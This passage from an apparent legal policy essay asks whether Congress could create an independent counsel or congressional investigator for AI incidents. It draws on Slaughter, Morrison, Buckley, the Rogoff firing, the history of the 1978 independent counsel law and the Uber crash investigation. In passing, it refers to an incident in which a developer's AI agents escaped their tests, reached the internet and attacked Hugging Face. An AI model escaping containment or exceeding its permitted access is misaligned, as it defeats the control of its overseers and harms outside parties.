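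In July 2026, all 17 federal judges in western Washington chose Roger Rogoff, a former judge and prosecutor, as US attorney in Seattle. Trump fired him less than an hour later, according to ABC News' *Judge overturns Trump's decision to fire court-appointed US attorney in Seattle* (2026). The administration had already fired US attorneys chosen by judges in Virginia and northern New York, but Rogoff was apparently the first to sue.

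On October 1, Judge Stanley Bastian ruled the dismissal unlawful and reinstated Rogoff. He relied on the statute's wording, noting that it does not provide for the appointee to serve "until the president fires the person selected". Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Rogoff's Return As Seattle US Atty* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put the reinstatement on hold.

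Three appeals judges heard the case on October 23. Mark Freeman argued for the Justice Department that a prosecutor's power is "awesome" and that the President must therefore be "the one who can be blamed for it", as Seidel reported in *Federal appeals panel considers who can fire top federal prosecutors*. Rogoff's lawyer, Donald Verrilli, replied that Congress wants Senate-confirmed people to run these offices and that the administration was evading this requirement. One judge said the firing had caused "chaos" but doubted that it was overreach, because the President already controls the office through the Attorney General, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judge Hints Trump US Atty Firing OK Despite 'Chaos'*. The panel does not appear to have ruled yet.

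The case may not settle much for an AI counsel. Congress never protected US attorneys from removal, and under another federal statute each one "is subject to removal by the President". The appeals court could therefore rule for Trump on the wording of the statutes without deciding the constitutional question. The judge's remark about the Attorney General would also not apply to an independent counsel, though a court might well consider the lack of control a worse problem.

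Rogoff won in the district court within three months and still could not return to work, so a court victory can have little practical effect. An AI counsel in the same position would be out of office while witnesses changed jobs and the developer replaced the models involved in the incident. The judges could appoint a successor, but the President might fire that person too.

### Investigating on behalf of Congress

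The Court left more room for officials who only investigate. The distinction comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Leaders of Congress had chosen four of the commission's six voting members, although the Constitution gives Congress no power to appoint executive officers. The Court held that the commission could still investigate and publish information, because Congress could have given that work to one of its own committees. But the commission could not make binding rules or sue people who broke the election laws.

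Roberts used this distinction twice in *Slaughter*. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". All six justices in the majority joined that passage. Later he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Justice Clarence Thomas did not join that part, so it has five votes. The Federal Trade Commission sues companies, so the Court did not need either passage to decide the case and could read both narrowly in future.

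Other passages in the Supreme Court's opinion are less encouraging. Roberts described both "investigative and prosecutorial" powers as quintessentially executive. He also wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and a subpoena to OpenAI could fit that description. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies that will probably lose their independence.

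These passages are consistent if what matters is the purpose of an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission investigates companies to enforce the law against them. Someone investigating to advise Congress on new laws would have a different purpose, even if both asked OpenAI for the same logs. This seems the most sensible interpretation, but no court has applied it to an investigator of private companies since *Slaughter*.

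To benefit from it, an AI investigator would have to give up most of what made the independent counsel powerful:

- **Criminal charges.** The investigator could not prosecute anyone, and would also lose the grand juries and search warrants that prosecutors use to build a case.
- **Lawsuits and fines.** *Buckley* treats the discretion to sue as executive, so somebody else would have to take a developer to court for breaking the law.
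- **Binding orders.** The investigator could recommend that a developer suspend a model or change how it isolates agents, but could not require it.
- **A place in the executive branch.** The investigator would have to work for Congress and report to it.

The investigator could probably keep the power to subpoena documents and testimony, because congressional committees have it. But in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over the President's financial records, the Court repeated that Congress may use subpoenas only for a valid legislative purpose and not for law enforcement. A demand for records showing how OpenAI's agents reached the internet would easily meet this standard, since Congress might want to regulate how developers isolate their tests. An inquiry meant only to establish whether one engineer had lied would be harder to justify.

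Enforcing the investigator's subpoenas would also take some care. Congress could not safely give the investigator a general power to sue, and only the Justice Department could prosecute a developer for contempt of Congress. A federal statute lets the Senate go to court to enforce its own subpoenas against private parties, so Congress could perhaps have the Senate's lawyers do the same for the investigator. The statute does not cover executive officials who withhold evidence in their official capacity.

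### An AI counsel who can prosecute

If Congress passed a close copy of the 1978 law for AI incidents, a developer under investigation would probably challenge it at the first subpoena, as Olson did. Lower courts have to follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly controls a case, even if later rulings have undermined its reasoning. They might uphold the office if it dealt with a single incident, the Attorney General had requested it and federal officials were among the suspects. If the only suspect was a private company, they would have more reason to decide that *Morrison* does not control.

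The Supreme Court would be much harder to persuade. If it applied *Edmond* and *Arthrex*, the counsel would be a principal officer, because no superior directed the work or could overrule the results. Appointment by judges would then be invalid, and *Slaughter* would rule out protection from removal. If the Court instead followed *Morrison* and classed the counsel as an inferior officer, it would still have to uphold the protection, and its majority considers prosecution central to the President's power. That seems unlikely but not impossible, since at least some of the six justices may want to keep *Morrison* for cases in which the executive investigates itself.

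The Court might keep the office even if it struck down the counsel's protection from removal. Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that the Court usually cuts out an invalid protection from removal and leaves the rest of the law in place. It did this in *Free Enterprise Fund*, and then held that the board's members were inferior officers partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission could now dismiss them at will. The same remedy would make it easier to defend having judges appoint an AI counsel. But the counsel would then have the same problem as Rogoff, who was protected mainly by the political damage that firing him would cause.

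The uncertainty would also affect any criminal case. ABC News reported that a judge in Virginia found Lindsey Halligan's appointment as acting US attorney unlawful and concluded that the courts had to dismiss her indictments of former FBI Director James Comey and of Letitia James. A developer's executives could also argue that an AI counsel's appointment was unlawful. If they won after three years of investigation, prosecutors might have to start again, and by then the time limit for bringing some charges could have passed.

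### An investigator who can only report

An investigator without the power to prosecute would have stronger legal protection from removal. The President could not dismiss someone who worked for Congress and used none of the President's power, so the developer and the White House would have less influence over the inquiry than they have over one by the Justice Department. The office would be safest with no enforcement duties, since even one power to impose penalties could make it an executive agency.

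Independence from Congress would be harder to achieve. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that freeing an agency from the President often makes it more subservient to Congress. An AI investigator would depend on Congress for money and possibly for appointment, and a majority friendly to a developer could cut the budget or narrow the inquiry. Requiring leaders of both parties to agree on the appointment would help, but they might not agree on anyone.

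Congress could not easily solve this by having judges make the appointment, as they did under the 1978 law. The Constitution lets courts appoint inferior officers, but someone who only gathers information for Congress may not be an officer. Rehnquist's argument that judges can recognize good prosecutors would not apply either, since the investigator would not prosecute. The investigator would therefore gain legal security but lose appointment by judges and the power to bring charges, both of which the 1978 law relied on.

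Losing protection from removal would matter most after an incident involving the Pentagon, because the executive could resist a demand for classified records. After an incident at a private developer, an investigator with subpoena power could still learn far more than METR's team did, because OpenAI would not set the questions or choose the dates. If the evidence pointed to a crime and the Justice Department declined to act, the investigator could send the evidence to a state attorney general.

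## Cost, results, complaints of abuse and the lapse of the law in 1999

Even if the Supreme Court would allow an independent counsel for AI incidents, Congress might not want one. It let the 1978 law expire in 1999 after years of complaints that counsels spent too much, took too long and treated suspects unfairly. Anyone who wants to revive the office has to show that Congress could limit its cost and the risk of abuse. Cost looks like the easier problem, because most of the money was spent on five very long investigations. Abuse is harder to prevent without giving the President's allies a way to stop an honest inquiry.

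### What the 20 investigations cost and achieved

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978*, the 20 investigations cost about $228.7 million up to September 2005. Twelve ended without charges. The other eight led to more than 60 guilty pleas and convictions, some of which courts later overturned.

Most of the people convicted were not the officials the counsels had set out to investigate. Only two of those officials had convictions that survived appeal. Michael Deaver, a former Reagan aide, received probation and a $100,000 fine for perjury. Housing Secretary Henry Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and Clinton later pardoned him.

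The table shows the largest investigations and some of the better-known smaller ones.

| Counsel | Subject | Appointment to final report | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexia Morrison | Theodore Olson's testimony to Congress | 1986–1989 | $2.1 million | No charges |
| Whitney North Seymour | Michael Deaver's lobbying after leaving the White House | 1986–1989 | $1.6 million | Deaver convicted of perjury |
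| Lawrence Walsh | Iran-Contra | 1986–1993 | $47.9 million | 14 people charged; 7 guilty pleas, 4 convictions (2 overturned); 6 pardons |
| James McKay | Lobbying by Franklyn Nofziger, a former Reagan aide; Attorney General Meese's finances | 1987–1988 | $2.8 million | Nofziger's conviction overturned; no charges against Meese |
| Arlin Adams, Larry Thompson | Corruption in housing grants under Secretary Samuel Pierce | 1990–1998 | $29.4 million | 11 guilty pleas, 6 convictions (1 overturned), 1 acquittal; no charges against Pierce |
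| Kenneth Starr, Robert Ray, Julie Thomas | Whitewater, Monica Lewinsky and other matters | 1994–2002 | $73.6 million | 14 guilty pleas, 3 convictions, 3 acquittals, 4 hung juries; no charges against the Clintons |
| Donald Smaltz | Gifts to Agriculture Secretary Mike Espy | 1994–2001 | $25.2 million | 8 guilty pleas, 1 no-contest plea, 6 convictions, 5 acquittals (including Espy's) |
| David Barrett | Henry Cisneros's statements to the FBI | 1995–2004 | $24.4 million | 4 guilty pleas, including Cisneros's |
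| Carol Elder Bruce | Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt's testimony to Congress | 1998–1999 | $7.2 million | No charges |
| Ralph Lancaster | Labor Secretary Alexis Herman and campaign contributions | 1998–2000 | $6.0 million | One foreign businessman charged; no charges against Herman |

The five largest investigations cost just over $200 million, or 88% of the total. The other fifteen together cost about $28 million, and eight of them cost less than $700,000 each. The twelve investigations that ended without charges made up less than 8% of the total cost.

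The figures for the early investigations are less reliable. In *Financial Audit* (1992), Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), estimated that nine counsels had spent $43 million by March 1992, but could not verify this because the counsels' records were poor. Five of the nine had failed to file some of the required spending reports. Counsels' own accounts also left out the cost of staff on loan from agencies such as the FBI. GAO added that cost in later reports.

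An AI investigation could not be as cheap as the smallest of these. One early counsel spent only $3,300 investigating the cocaine allegation against Carter's campaign manager. METR's team used free access to OpenAI's models worth over a hundred times as much, and that figure does not include lawyers, an office or a trial.

### Walsh and the Iran-Contra affair

In 1986 the public learned that members of the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran. Some of the profits had gone to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. That December the Special Division appointed Lawrence Walsh, a former judge and a Republican, to investigate Oliver North of the National Security Council staff and other officials.

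Walsh charged 14 people over more than six years. Seven pleaded guilty, including Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser. Juries convicted four others, including North and John Poindexter, another former national security adviser.

North and Poindexter had both testified to Congress under immunity, so prosecutors could not use their testimony against them. An appeals court found that this testimony had tainted Poindexter's trial and overturned all five of his convictions. It also overturned one of North's three convictions and sent the other two back to the trial court to check whether his testimony had tainted them. Walsh then dropped the case against North.

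Walsh also lost his case against Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief, because of government secrecy. The court dismissed the charges after the CIA refused to release classified information that Fernandez needed for his defence.

On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of the people Walsh had charged. Two of them, including former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, were still awaiting trial. After the appeals and pardons, only five convictions remained, those of a fund-raiser, a businessman, the head of a public relations firm, a retired Air Force general and a former CIA agent.

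Walsh was not mainly to blame for what looks like a poor return on $47.9 million. Congress had given witnesses immunity to get the facts out quickly, the CIA protected its secrets, and Bush used the pardon power, which no statute could limit. All three problems could arise again if a developer's AI agents escaped while working for the Pentagon. Congress could reduce the first by agreeing with the counsel on which witnesses should receive immunity, but protecting the counsel from removal would not help with the other two.

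### Starr, from Whitewater to Lewinsky

The Whitewater investigation began as a bank fraud case. Bill and Hillary Clinton had invested in an Arkansas land company with James and Susan McDougal, whose savings and loan association, Madison Guaranty, later failed. The 1978 law had lapsed when pressure grew for an outside investigator, so Attorney General Janet Reno appointed Robert Fiske herself in early 1994. In August, after Congress renewed the law, the Special Division replaced Fiske with Kenneth Starr, a former appeals court judge.

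In the bank fraud investigation, juries convicted both McDougals and the governor of Arkansas, Jim Guy Tucker. Others pleaded guilty, including Webster Hubbell, formerly the third-ranking official in the Justice Department.

Meanwhile, the Special Division had expanded Starr's jurisdiction three times in 1996, at Reno's request or with her agreement:

- In March it added the firing of staff in the White House travel office.
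- In June it added the misuse of confidential FBI files by White House staff.
- In October it added possible false statements to Congress by Bernard Nussbaum, a former White House counsel.

None of these three matters led to charges. The fourth expansion, the one most people remember, came after Starr obtained recordings in January 1998 suggesting that Monica Lewinsky, a former White House aide, and others might be obstructing a lawsuit that Paula Jones had brought against Clinton. He took the matter to the Justice Department. According to *Statement of Samuel Dash*, two officials there listened to the recordings, and Reno quickly decided that someone had to investigate but that her department could not. The Special Division added the matter to Starr's jurisdiction on January 16.

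Eight months later Starr sent the House a report on possible grounds for impeachment, as the 1978 law required. The House impeached Clinton in December 1998, and the Senate acquitted him in February 1999. Starr's successor, Robert Ray, found insufficient evidence that either of the Clintons had knowingly taken part in any Whitewater crime. In January 2001 Ray declined to prosecute Clinton over the Jones case, after Clinton admitted giving "evasive and misleading answers" and accepted a five-year suspension of his law licence.

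An investigation of a failed land deal ended with an inquiry into whether the President had lied about a sexual relationship. Reno approved this final expansion, as she had the earlier ones, so Starr did not get there by ignoring the rules. But few people would have set up an independent office in 1994 to investigate testimony in a private lawsuit unrelated to the bank.

### Smaltz and the companies that gave gifts to Espy

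Donald Smaltz's investigation of gifts to Mike Espy is the closest precedent for a case against an AI developer, because Smaltz charged companies as well as officials. Tyson Foods, a large poultry producer, pleaded guilty to giving gratuities to Espy and his girlfriend.

Crop Growers pleaded no contest and paid a $2 million fine. Smaltz also settled civil cases with the investment firm Smith Barney, which paid $1.05 million over a Super Bowl ticket, and with the Robert Mondavi wine company, which paid $100,000 and the costs of the investigation.

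Sun-Diamond Growers, a California farm cooperative, fought the charges, and a jury convicted it on eight of nine counts. Its convictions for fraud and illegal campaign contributions survived on appeal, but its gratuity convictions did not. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to link a gift to a specific official act, not just show that the recipient had power over Sun-Diamond's business.

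Smaltz charged Espy with dozens of offences, and in December 1998 a jury acquitted Espy of all the remaining charges. Clinton pardoned several people whom Smaltz had convicted.

Smaltz's record against companies was much better than his record against Espy. By 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service, his cases had led to $11.8 million in fines, penalties and other payments, nearly half of what the investigation cost. In another counsel's housing investigation, Benton Mortgage Company pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a $1 million fine.

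These cases show that a counsel could hold a company to account and recover a good deal of money. But Smaltz had to prove who gave what to whom, and why, rather than explain how a complex system had failed. His main suspect was also a cabinet member, whom the law covered automatically.

His civil settlements would also be controversial today. Reno (1999), in *Statement of Janet Reno*, said the Justice Department did not think independent counsels could bind the government in civil suits and settlements. She thought Congress had intended counsels to handle civil matters only when a criminal case required it. Congress would need to settle this point in a law for AI incidents, since a developer may be much more likely to face civil penalties than a conviction.

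### Money and time

The most common complaint about independent counsels was that they had unlimited money. This was nearly true in law, because the statute set no fixed limit. GAO checked the accounts, but its *Financial Audit* gave no opinion on whether the spending was reasonable.

Most counsels nevertheless spent little. The strongest evidence for the complaint is David Barrett's investigation of Cisneros, who had made false statements to the FBI during a background check. Cisneros pleaded guilty in September 1999. In 2001 the Special Division kept Barrett's office open, and it did not restrict him to finishing up until March 2003. He filed his final report in August 2004, almost five years after the plea.

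It is hard to say whether the Justice Department would have spent less on the same cases. Samuel Dash, who had been chief counsel to the Senate Watergate Committee, told senators in 1999 that complex white-collar cases took the department just as long and cost just as much. He had good evidence that they took as long. The department had investigated Representative Joseph McDade for four years before charging him with bribery, and a large investigation of fraud in Pentagon contracts was still going after six years. But Dash offered no figures on cost.

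The best available comparison is with prosecutors whom the Attorney General appointed. Fiske spent $6.1 million on Whitewater in about seven months, a little under $1 million a month, while Starr and his successors spent about $800,000 a month. The comparison is rough because some of Fiske's spending went on setting up an office, but it suggests that the Whitewater investigation became so expensive because it lasted more than seven years, not because judges had appointed the prosecutor. Another counsel appointed by the Attorney General, John Danforth, spent $15.5 million investigating the government's 1993 siege of a religious group near Waco, Texas.

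Patrick Fitzgerald's investigation into the leak of a CIA employee's identity was much cheaper. The Justice Department chose Fitzgerald, a US attorney, in 2003, and he had spent only about $900,000 by September 2005. He already had an office, whereas an independent counsel had to rent one, hire staff and answer freedom of information requests. An AI counsel would also have to find engineers and buy computing power. Congress could keep a technical staff of civil servants in place between cases, which would probably save more than strictly limiting each counsel's budget.

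Investigations sometimes ran long for reasons outside the counsel's control. In his Senate testimony, *Statement of Kenneth Starr*, Starr (1999) described how Tucker had argued that his case fell outside Starr's jurisdiction. A trial judge agreed and dismissed the charges. Starr won on appeal, but the dispute took 16 months. A US attorney would not have faced it, because a US attorney's authority does not depend on a court order defining one case.

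For the same reason, Starr opposed a fixed time limit, which would encourage defence lawyers to "run out the clock". A developer could afford to do that. But an AI counsel who took eight years, as the housing investigation did, would publish findings about models the industry had long since replaced. Congress could ask for an early public report on the causes of the incident and let any prosecution take longer.

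### One case and a growing jurisdiction

Like Scalia in 1988, Reno argued that counsels had a strong incentive to prosecute because each had only one case. A counsel who charged nobody might appear to have wasted years of work and millions of dollars.

Some results point to restraint. Twelve counsels charged nobody, Starr did not charge either of the Clintons, and the counsels in the housing case did not charge Secretary Pierce. But the twelve cases show less restraint than their number suggests, because the law sent many weak cases to counsels. Reno said that it sometimes made her department act on allegations that it would never have pursued against anyone else. An ordinary prosecutor might have closed some of the twelve cases in a few days.

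The record better supports a narrower complaint, that some counsels took far too long to decide that a matter was not worth pursuing, although they were usually willing to drop a case when the evidence was weak. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Reauthorization of the Independent Counsel Statute, Part I* (2000), a record of hearings held in March 1999, former Attorney General William Barr described most cases under the law as "nonsense" that did not merit years of investigation. When a congressman asked for a list, Barr named only a few, including the Espy and Cisneros cases. Barr was right about Cisneros, but the Espy investigation is harder to dismiss because a major company had pleaded guilty.

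The growth of Starr's investigation also made the Justice Department look weaker than it was. Reno could have refused to let him take on new matters, and Starr said he had not sought some of the matters she gave him. If she had not given them to him, she would have had to request a new counsel each time, with a new office and staff.

But the judges weakened this control by holding that they could give a counsel any matter "related" to the original one without the Attorney General's consent. Reno thought the courts interpreted "related" much too broadly. Starr used this route to investigate Hubbell's taxes because he did not want to ask Hubbell's former colleagues at the Justice Department for permission. A trial judge then dismissed the tax charges as outside Starr's jurisdiction, but an appeals court reinstated them.

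An AI counsel would face a similar problem almost at once. After the attack on Hugging Face, a counsel might want to examine earlier message boards, other escapes from OpenAI's tests and perhaps the company's statements to investors. The message boards and other escapes would help explain the incident, but the statements to investors could lead to an ordinary fraud case that other prosecutors could handle just as well. A law could let the counsel follow an incident's technical causes wherever they led, and require the counsel to pass unrelated crimes to someone else.

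### Who chose the counsel

Many Democrats saw Starr as a partisan Republican. The judges had chosen him over Fiske, whom Reno had recommended. According to Starr, the judges stressed that they were not dissatisfied with Fiske. The law was supposed to keep the Attorney General from choosing the counsel, so they thought someone else should take over.

Fiske was also a Republican. The usual practice was to choose someone from the party out of power, on the theory that the public would trust such a person not to protect the President. Cox, who investigated Nixon, was a Democrat. The practice makes it easy for a President's supporters to call an investigation partisan. But choosing a member of the President's own party does not solve the problem, since Republicans attacked Walsh, a fellow Republican, as fiercely as Democrats later attacked Starr.

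Nobody at the House hearing produced evidence that the judges had appointed an unqualified counsel. When Representative Lindsey Graham asked for one example, former Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti said he had not based his criticism on individual counsels, according to the House Judiciary Committee. Fears of bias are harder to test because prosecutors can reasonably disagree about whether to bring a case.

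It seems clear that appointment by judges did not protect counsels from political attack. Barr thought it made them weaker. Nixon had to tear apart his own Justice Department to get rid of Cox, whereas an Attorney General had little reason to defend a counsel whom someone else had chosen. Starr also complained that the judges themselves were attacked and could not respond.

A counsel investigating a developer could expect a similar campaign, especially if the counsel's technical staff had worked for a competitor. The judges could reduce the risk by publishing their reasons for choosing the counsel and any financial interests that the counsel and senior staff held in AI companies.

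### Harm to people whom counsels never charged

Civiletti (1999) testified that the publicity from an investigation damaged suspects' reputations, often beyond repair, even when it ended without charges. He also shared Scalia's concern that an independent counsel started with a person and then looked for a crime.

The best example of this harm is James McKay's report on Edwin Meese. McKay decided in 1988 not to prosecute Meese, but wrote that his conduct in some instances "probably violated the criminal law". Without a prosecution, Meese had no trial in which to clear his name. Reno pointed out that prosecutors do not normally publish such accusations, and that having to write a report encouraged counsels to investigate too much. Starr agreed that Congress should abolish final reports.

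The law reimbursed legal fees only for suspects who were never charged, so Espy could not recover his even though a jury had acquitted him. The rule must also have been hard on less prominent people. Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, whose state had gone through both Starr's and Smaltz's investigations, said that some people had pleaded guilty because they could no longer afford lawyers. He gave no names, but the claim is plausible.

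This complaint is the best supported, and it matters a great deal for AI because a counsel would need testimony from engineers who could not afford a long defence. Congress could repay the legal fees of people who are acquitted as well as those who are never charged.

The counsel would still need to publish a final report, because other developers could not learn from an incident if the findings stayed secret. But the report could explain how a test had failed, and why nobody would face charges, without naming junior employees or suggesting that they were probably guilty. Companies and senior executives have a weaker claim to anonymity.

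### Public trust

The law's supporters thought its main benefit was public trust, especially when a counsel cleared a suspect. Dash's best example was the death of Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, in 1993. Fiske concluded that Foster had killed himself, and critics accused Fiske of protecting the White House. When Starr reached the same conclusion in 1997, most people accepted it.

This comparison is less clear than Dash suggested. Starr was the second prosecutor to reach that conclusion, and Clinton's opponents had more reason to trust him, so some of the difference may have had nothing to do with who appointed him. But Dash also noted that the press largely accepted two counsels' decisions not to charge Meese. By contrast, when a special prosecutor appointed by Attorney General Barr found no misconduct in the Justice Department's handling of a bank fraud case, critics called the finding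 a whitewash.

The investigations that few people remember support Dash's argument better than the famous ones. Jacob Stein investigated eleven allegations against Meese in 1984, while Meese was waiting to become Attorney General, and found no basis for charges on any of them. The investigation took less than six months and cost $312,000. An investigation of Eli Segal, a White House official under Clinton, ended without charges after nine months.

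Trust fell when investigations were long and politically important. Polls showed that the public disliked Starr. Dash argued that people would have trusted a Lewinsky investigation by Reno's department even less. He was probably right, but the 1978 law's supporters had promised more than an investigator whom people distrusted less than the department.

An AI counsel might divide the two parties less, because most incidents would not put a President at risk of removal. A finding that OpenAI's agents had escaped by accident would also be more believable from someone neither OpenAI nor the White House had chosen.

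### How the law lost its supporters

In 1994 Congress had renewed the law by large majorities, 317 to 105 in the House and 76 to 21 in the Senate. Reno had strongly supported it. She told senators in 1993 that the Justice Department had "an inherent conflict" when it investigated senior members of the administration, and she thought Walsh's investigation proved the need for the law.

By early 1999 much of this support had gone. The American Bar Association, the largest organisation of US lawyers, had backed the law for two decades, but in February many of its leading members came out against renewal (DeBenedictis, 1999, *Leading By Example*). The association now held that counsels were unaccountable, showed too little concern for time and money, and pursued a single target too relentlessly. Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, also changed its mind. Public Citizen (1999), a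 consumer group that had taken part in the debate over the original law, opposed renewing it without significant reforms.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held five hearings between February 24 and April 14, weeks after the Senate acquitted Clinton. Reno testified on March 17 that she had "reluctantly" decided to oppose renewal.

Reno mainly argued that nobody could fix the law within the Constitution. After *Morrison*, the Attorney General had to keep an important role. But as long as a member of the President's cabinet decided whether to request a counsel, people would suspect political motives whichever way the decision went. She concluded that "the very thing that makes the statute constitutional" also stopped it from working.

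Starr testified on April 14 and agreed with her, although his office and her department had often been at odds. He argued that the law seemed to force the Attorney General to act but gave no court the power to enforce it. In his view, counsels were less independent than the law led the public to expect, and the law encouraged Congress to leave difficult inquiries to prosecutors. He also thought the Justice Department could hinder a counsel by refusing help.

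This testimony was powerful because both witnesses had used the law, though neither was entirely disinterested. Reno wanted her department to regain a power that Congress had taken away, and every former Attorney General who testified that year took the same side. Starr admitted that returning to the older system could allow a President to fire a prosecutor without facing consequences.

Dash thought that nothing important had changed since 1993 and that Reno and the bar association had given in to attacks on Starr. Senator Joseph Lieberman (1999) similarly warned in *Independent Counsel Law Reauthorization Hearing Statement* against judging the law by one counsel's conduct. They had a point, since the complaints about Starr closely resembled the earlier ones about Walsh, which Reno had rejected. But two of the most important investigations had ended in the same kind of bitterness, so it was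 reasonable to suspect that the design of the office was partly responsible.

### The limits that reformers proposed

Some members of Congress wanted to repair the law. Dickey had introduced a bill, H.R. 117, that would have let the Attorney General issue subpoenas before deciding whether to request a counsel. It would also have narrowed each counsel's jurisdiction, banned counsels from practising law privately and paid the legal fees of people they failed to convict. After two years, a counsel would have needed Congress to approve the office's budget.

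The subpoena power would be especially useful in an AI case, because a developer's records may be the only way to tell whether an incident deserves a full investigation. The budget rule is riskier, because although it would have forced a counsel like Barrett to justify his spending, a congressional majority friendly to a developer could use it to close the case. Dickey introduced the bill in three successive Congresses, but it never reached a vote of the full House.

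Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom Nixon had fired, no longer favoured temporary prosecutors. In a newspaper article in March 1999, he and Philip Heymann, a former head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, argued that any office set up to pursue one person would tend to be relentless. They wanted the Criminal Division to handle these cases, with rules to keep the President's political appointees out. Before dropping a case, the division's head would have to consult three predecessors, at least one of them appointed by a President of the other party. Under this plan, experienced staff would have handled the cases and had other work competing for their attention, but the head of the division would still have worked for the President.

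A more detailed plan came from two former Senate leaders, the Republican Robert Dole, who had opposed the law in 1994, and the Democrat George Mitchell, who had supported it. Their group published its recommendations in the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings Institution's *Project on the Independent Counsel Statute* (1999). The group had meant to suggest changes to the law, but by May it was obvious that Congress would not renew it, so they designed a replacement.

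Under their plan, the Attorney General would choose the counsel, define the case and set a budget. The counsel would have no general authority over "related matters". Within these limits, the counsel could bring charges without anyone's approval, and the Attorney General could dismiss the counsel only for good cause. After two years, and every year after that, the Attorney General could end the investigation for any reason but would have to explain the decision publicly.

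The two-year review was well targeted, since all five of the most expensive investigations lasted much longer than two years and eleven of the other fifteen ended sooner. It would have given the Attorney General a reason to ask Barrett, for example, why his case was still open. But it would also have let Reno end Starr's investigation of her own President in 1996, when Starr had already won several convictions. Dole and Mitchell relied on public anger to prevent this, as it had after Nixon fired Cox.

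John Roberts, who wrote the opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* 27 years later, was one of the eight people who joined them in these unanimous recommendations. The group thought that history "demonstrates conclusively" why a special counsel should be removable only for cause. It wanted the Attorney General to grant this protection by regulation, and a later Attorney General could withdraw it, so the recommendation is consistent with Roberts's later opinion. But it shows that he once accepted the practical case for protecting a prosecutor who investigates the President's associates.

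The Justice Department adopted only part of the plan. Thornburgh, Tuohey and Davidson (1999) pointed out in *Attorney General's Special Counsel Regulations* that the department's 1999 regulations gave the Attorney General more power to overrule a counsel than the group had wanted.

Who should apply such limits in an AI case depends on the suspects. If only a private developer is under investigation and the White House has no stake in the case, the Attorney General could review the investigation's budget and length without much danger. If the government was using the developer's models, the executive could use the same power to protect itself. Congress could then require the Attorney General to give reasons to leaders of both parties before cutting off money or ending the case. A determined President could still shut the case down, but doing so quietly would be much harder.

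### What the sunset clause did

The independent counsel law lapsed in 1999 under its sunset clause, without a vote in Congress to repeal it. Its opponents therefore did not need to win a vote or agree on what should replace it.

The sunset clause had worked fairly well for most of the law's life. Dole and Mitchell's group called the law an experiment that Congress had wisely chosen to review every five years. Each renewal let Congress correct mistakes, such as the low threshold that had led to investigations of cocaine use. A permanent law might have kept those mistakes for much longer.

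But the clause also made the law's survival depend on whichever investigation had most recently angered people. The law lapsed in 1992 while Republicans were furious with Walsh. Congress brought it back because of allegations against Clinton, then let it lapse again in 1999 while Democrats were furious with Starr. If the deadline had fallen in 1997, before most people had heard of Lewinsky, Congress might well have renewed the law with tighter limits. Starr himself supported letting it lapse and reconsidering it after a cooling-off period, but Congress never revived it.

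The evidence from the 20 investigations supported a more moderate response than letting the law lapse. It showed that some counsels needed a firmer way to end their work and that people who were never convicted needed better protection, but not that most counsels were extravagant or abusive. The lapse also did not save money on the most troubled cases, because counsels already in office could continue, and Barrett did so for years.

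A sunset clause would make sense for an AI counsel because the technology changes so quickly, but a developer under investigation would have a strong reason to lobby against renewal. Congress could require a vote before the law expired, so that members could not end it by doing nothing. It could also ask GAO to study whether the counsels' findings were accurate and useful, because in 1999 Congress had detailed accounts of the earlier counsels' spending but no comparable study of the public benefit.

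## What a prosecutor can and cannot find out about a technical failure

The fifth premise is that a prosecutor would find out what the public needs to know about a technical failure. A prosecutor can force a developer to hand over almost any record, and nobody is better placed to investigate people who lie about an incident. But prosecutors investigate whether a particular person committed a particular crime. Much of what other developers need to know falls outside that question, and the people who could explain it have good reasons to keep quiet.

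### One crash and two investigations

In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber had put an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. Prosecutors and safety investigators both examined the crash, and investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

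In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings 20 months after the crash. It also blamed Vasquez's inattention, but it explained what had gone wrong with the car. The sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also turned off the car maker's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had done too little to check that its test drivers were watching the road.

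The prosecutors may well have been right about the law, but their case established only that a driver had been careless. Other companies testing self-driving cars needed to know about the software and Uber's supervision of its drivers.

### What a prosecutor can compel

A federal prosecutor would normally start with a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear evidence in private and decide whether to bring charges. Its subpoenas can demand documents and testimony long before any trial. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its records are incriminating, because the constitutional right against self-incrimination protects people, not companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that even a man who ran his own small companies had to hand over their records. OpenAI would have had to produce its logs, training records and staff messages, including many that METR's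 team could not see.

A search warrant is useful if the prosecutor fears that someone will delete the evidence. Once a judge finds probable cause to believe that a place contains evidence of a crime, agents can search it without warning. But prosecutors would probably not learn much about an AI model from a raid alone. The largest models run across many machines and depend on the developer's own software, so prosecutors would still need the developer's staff to show them how the system worked.

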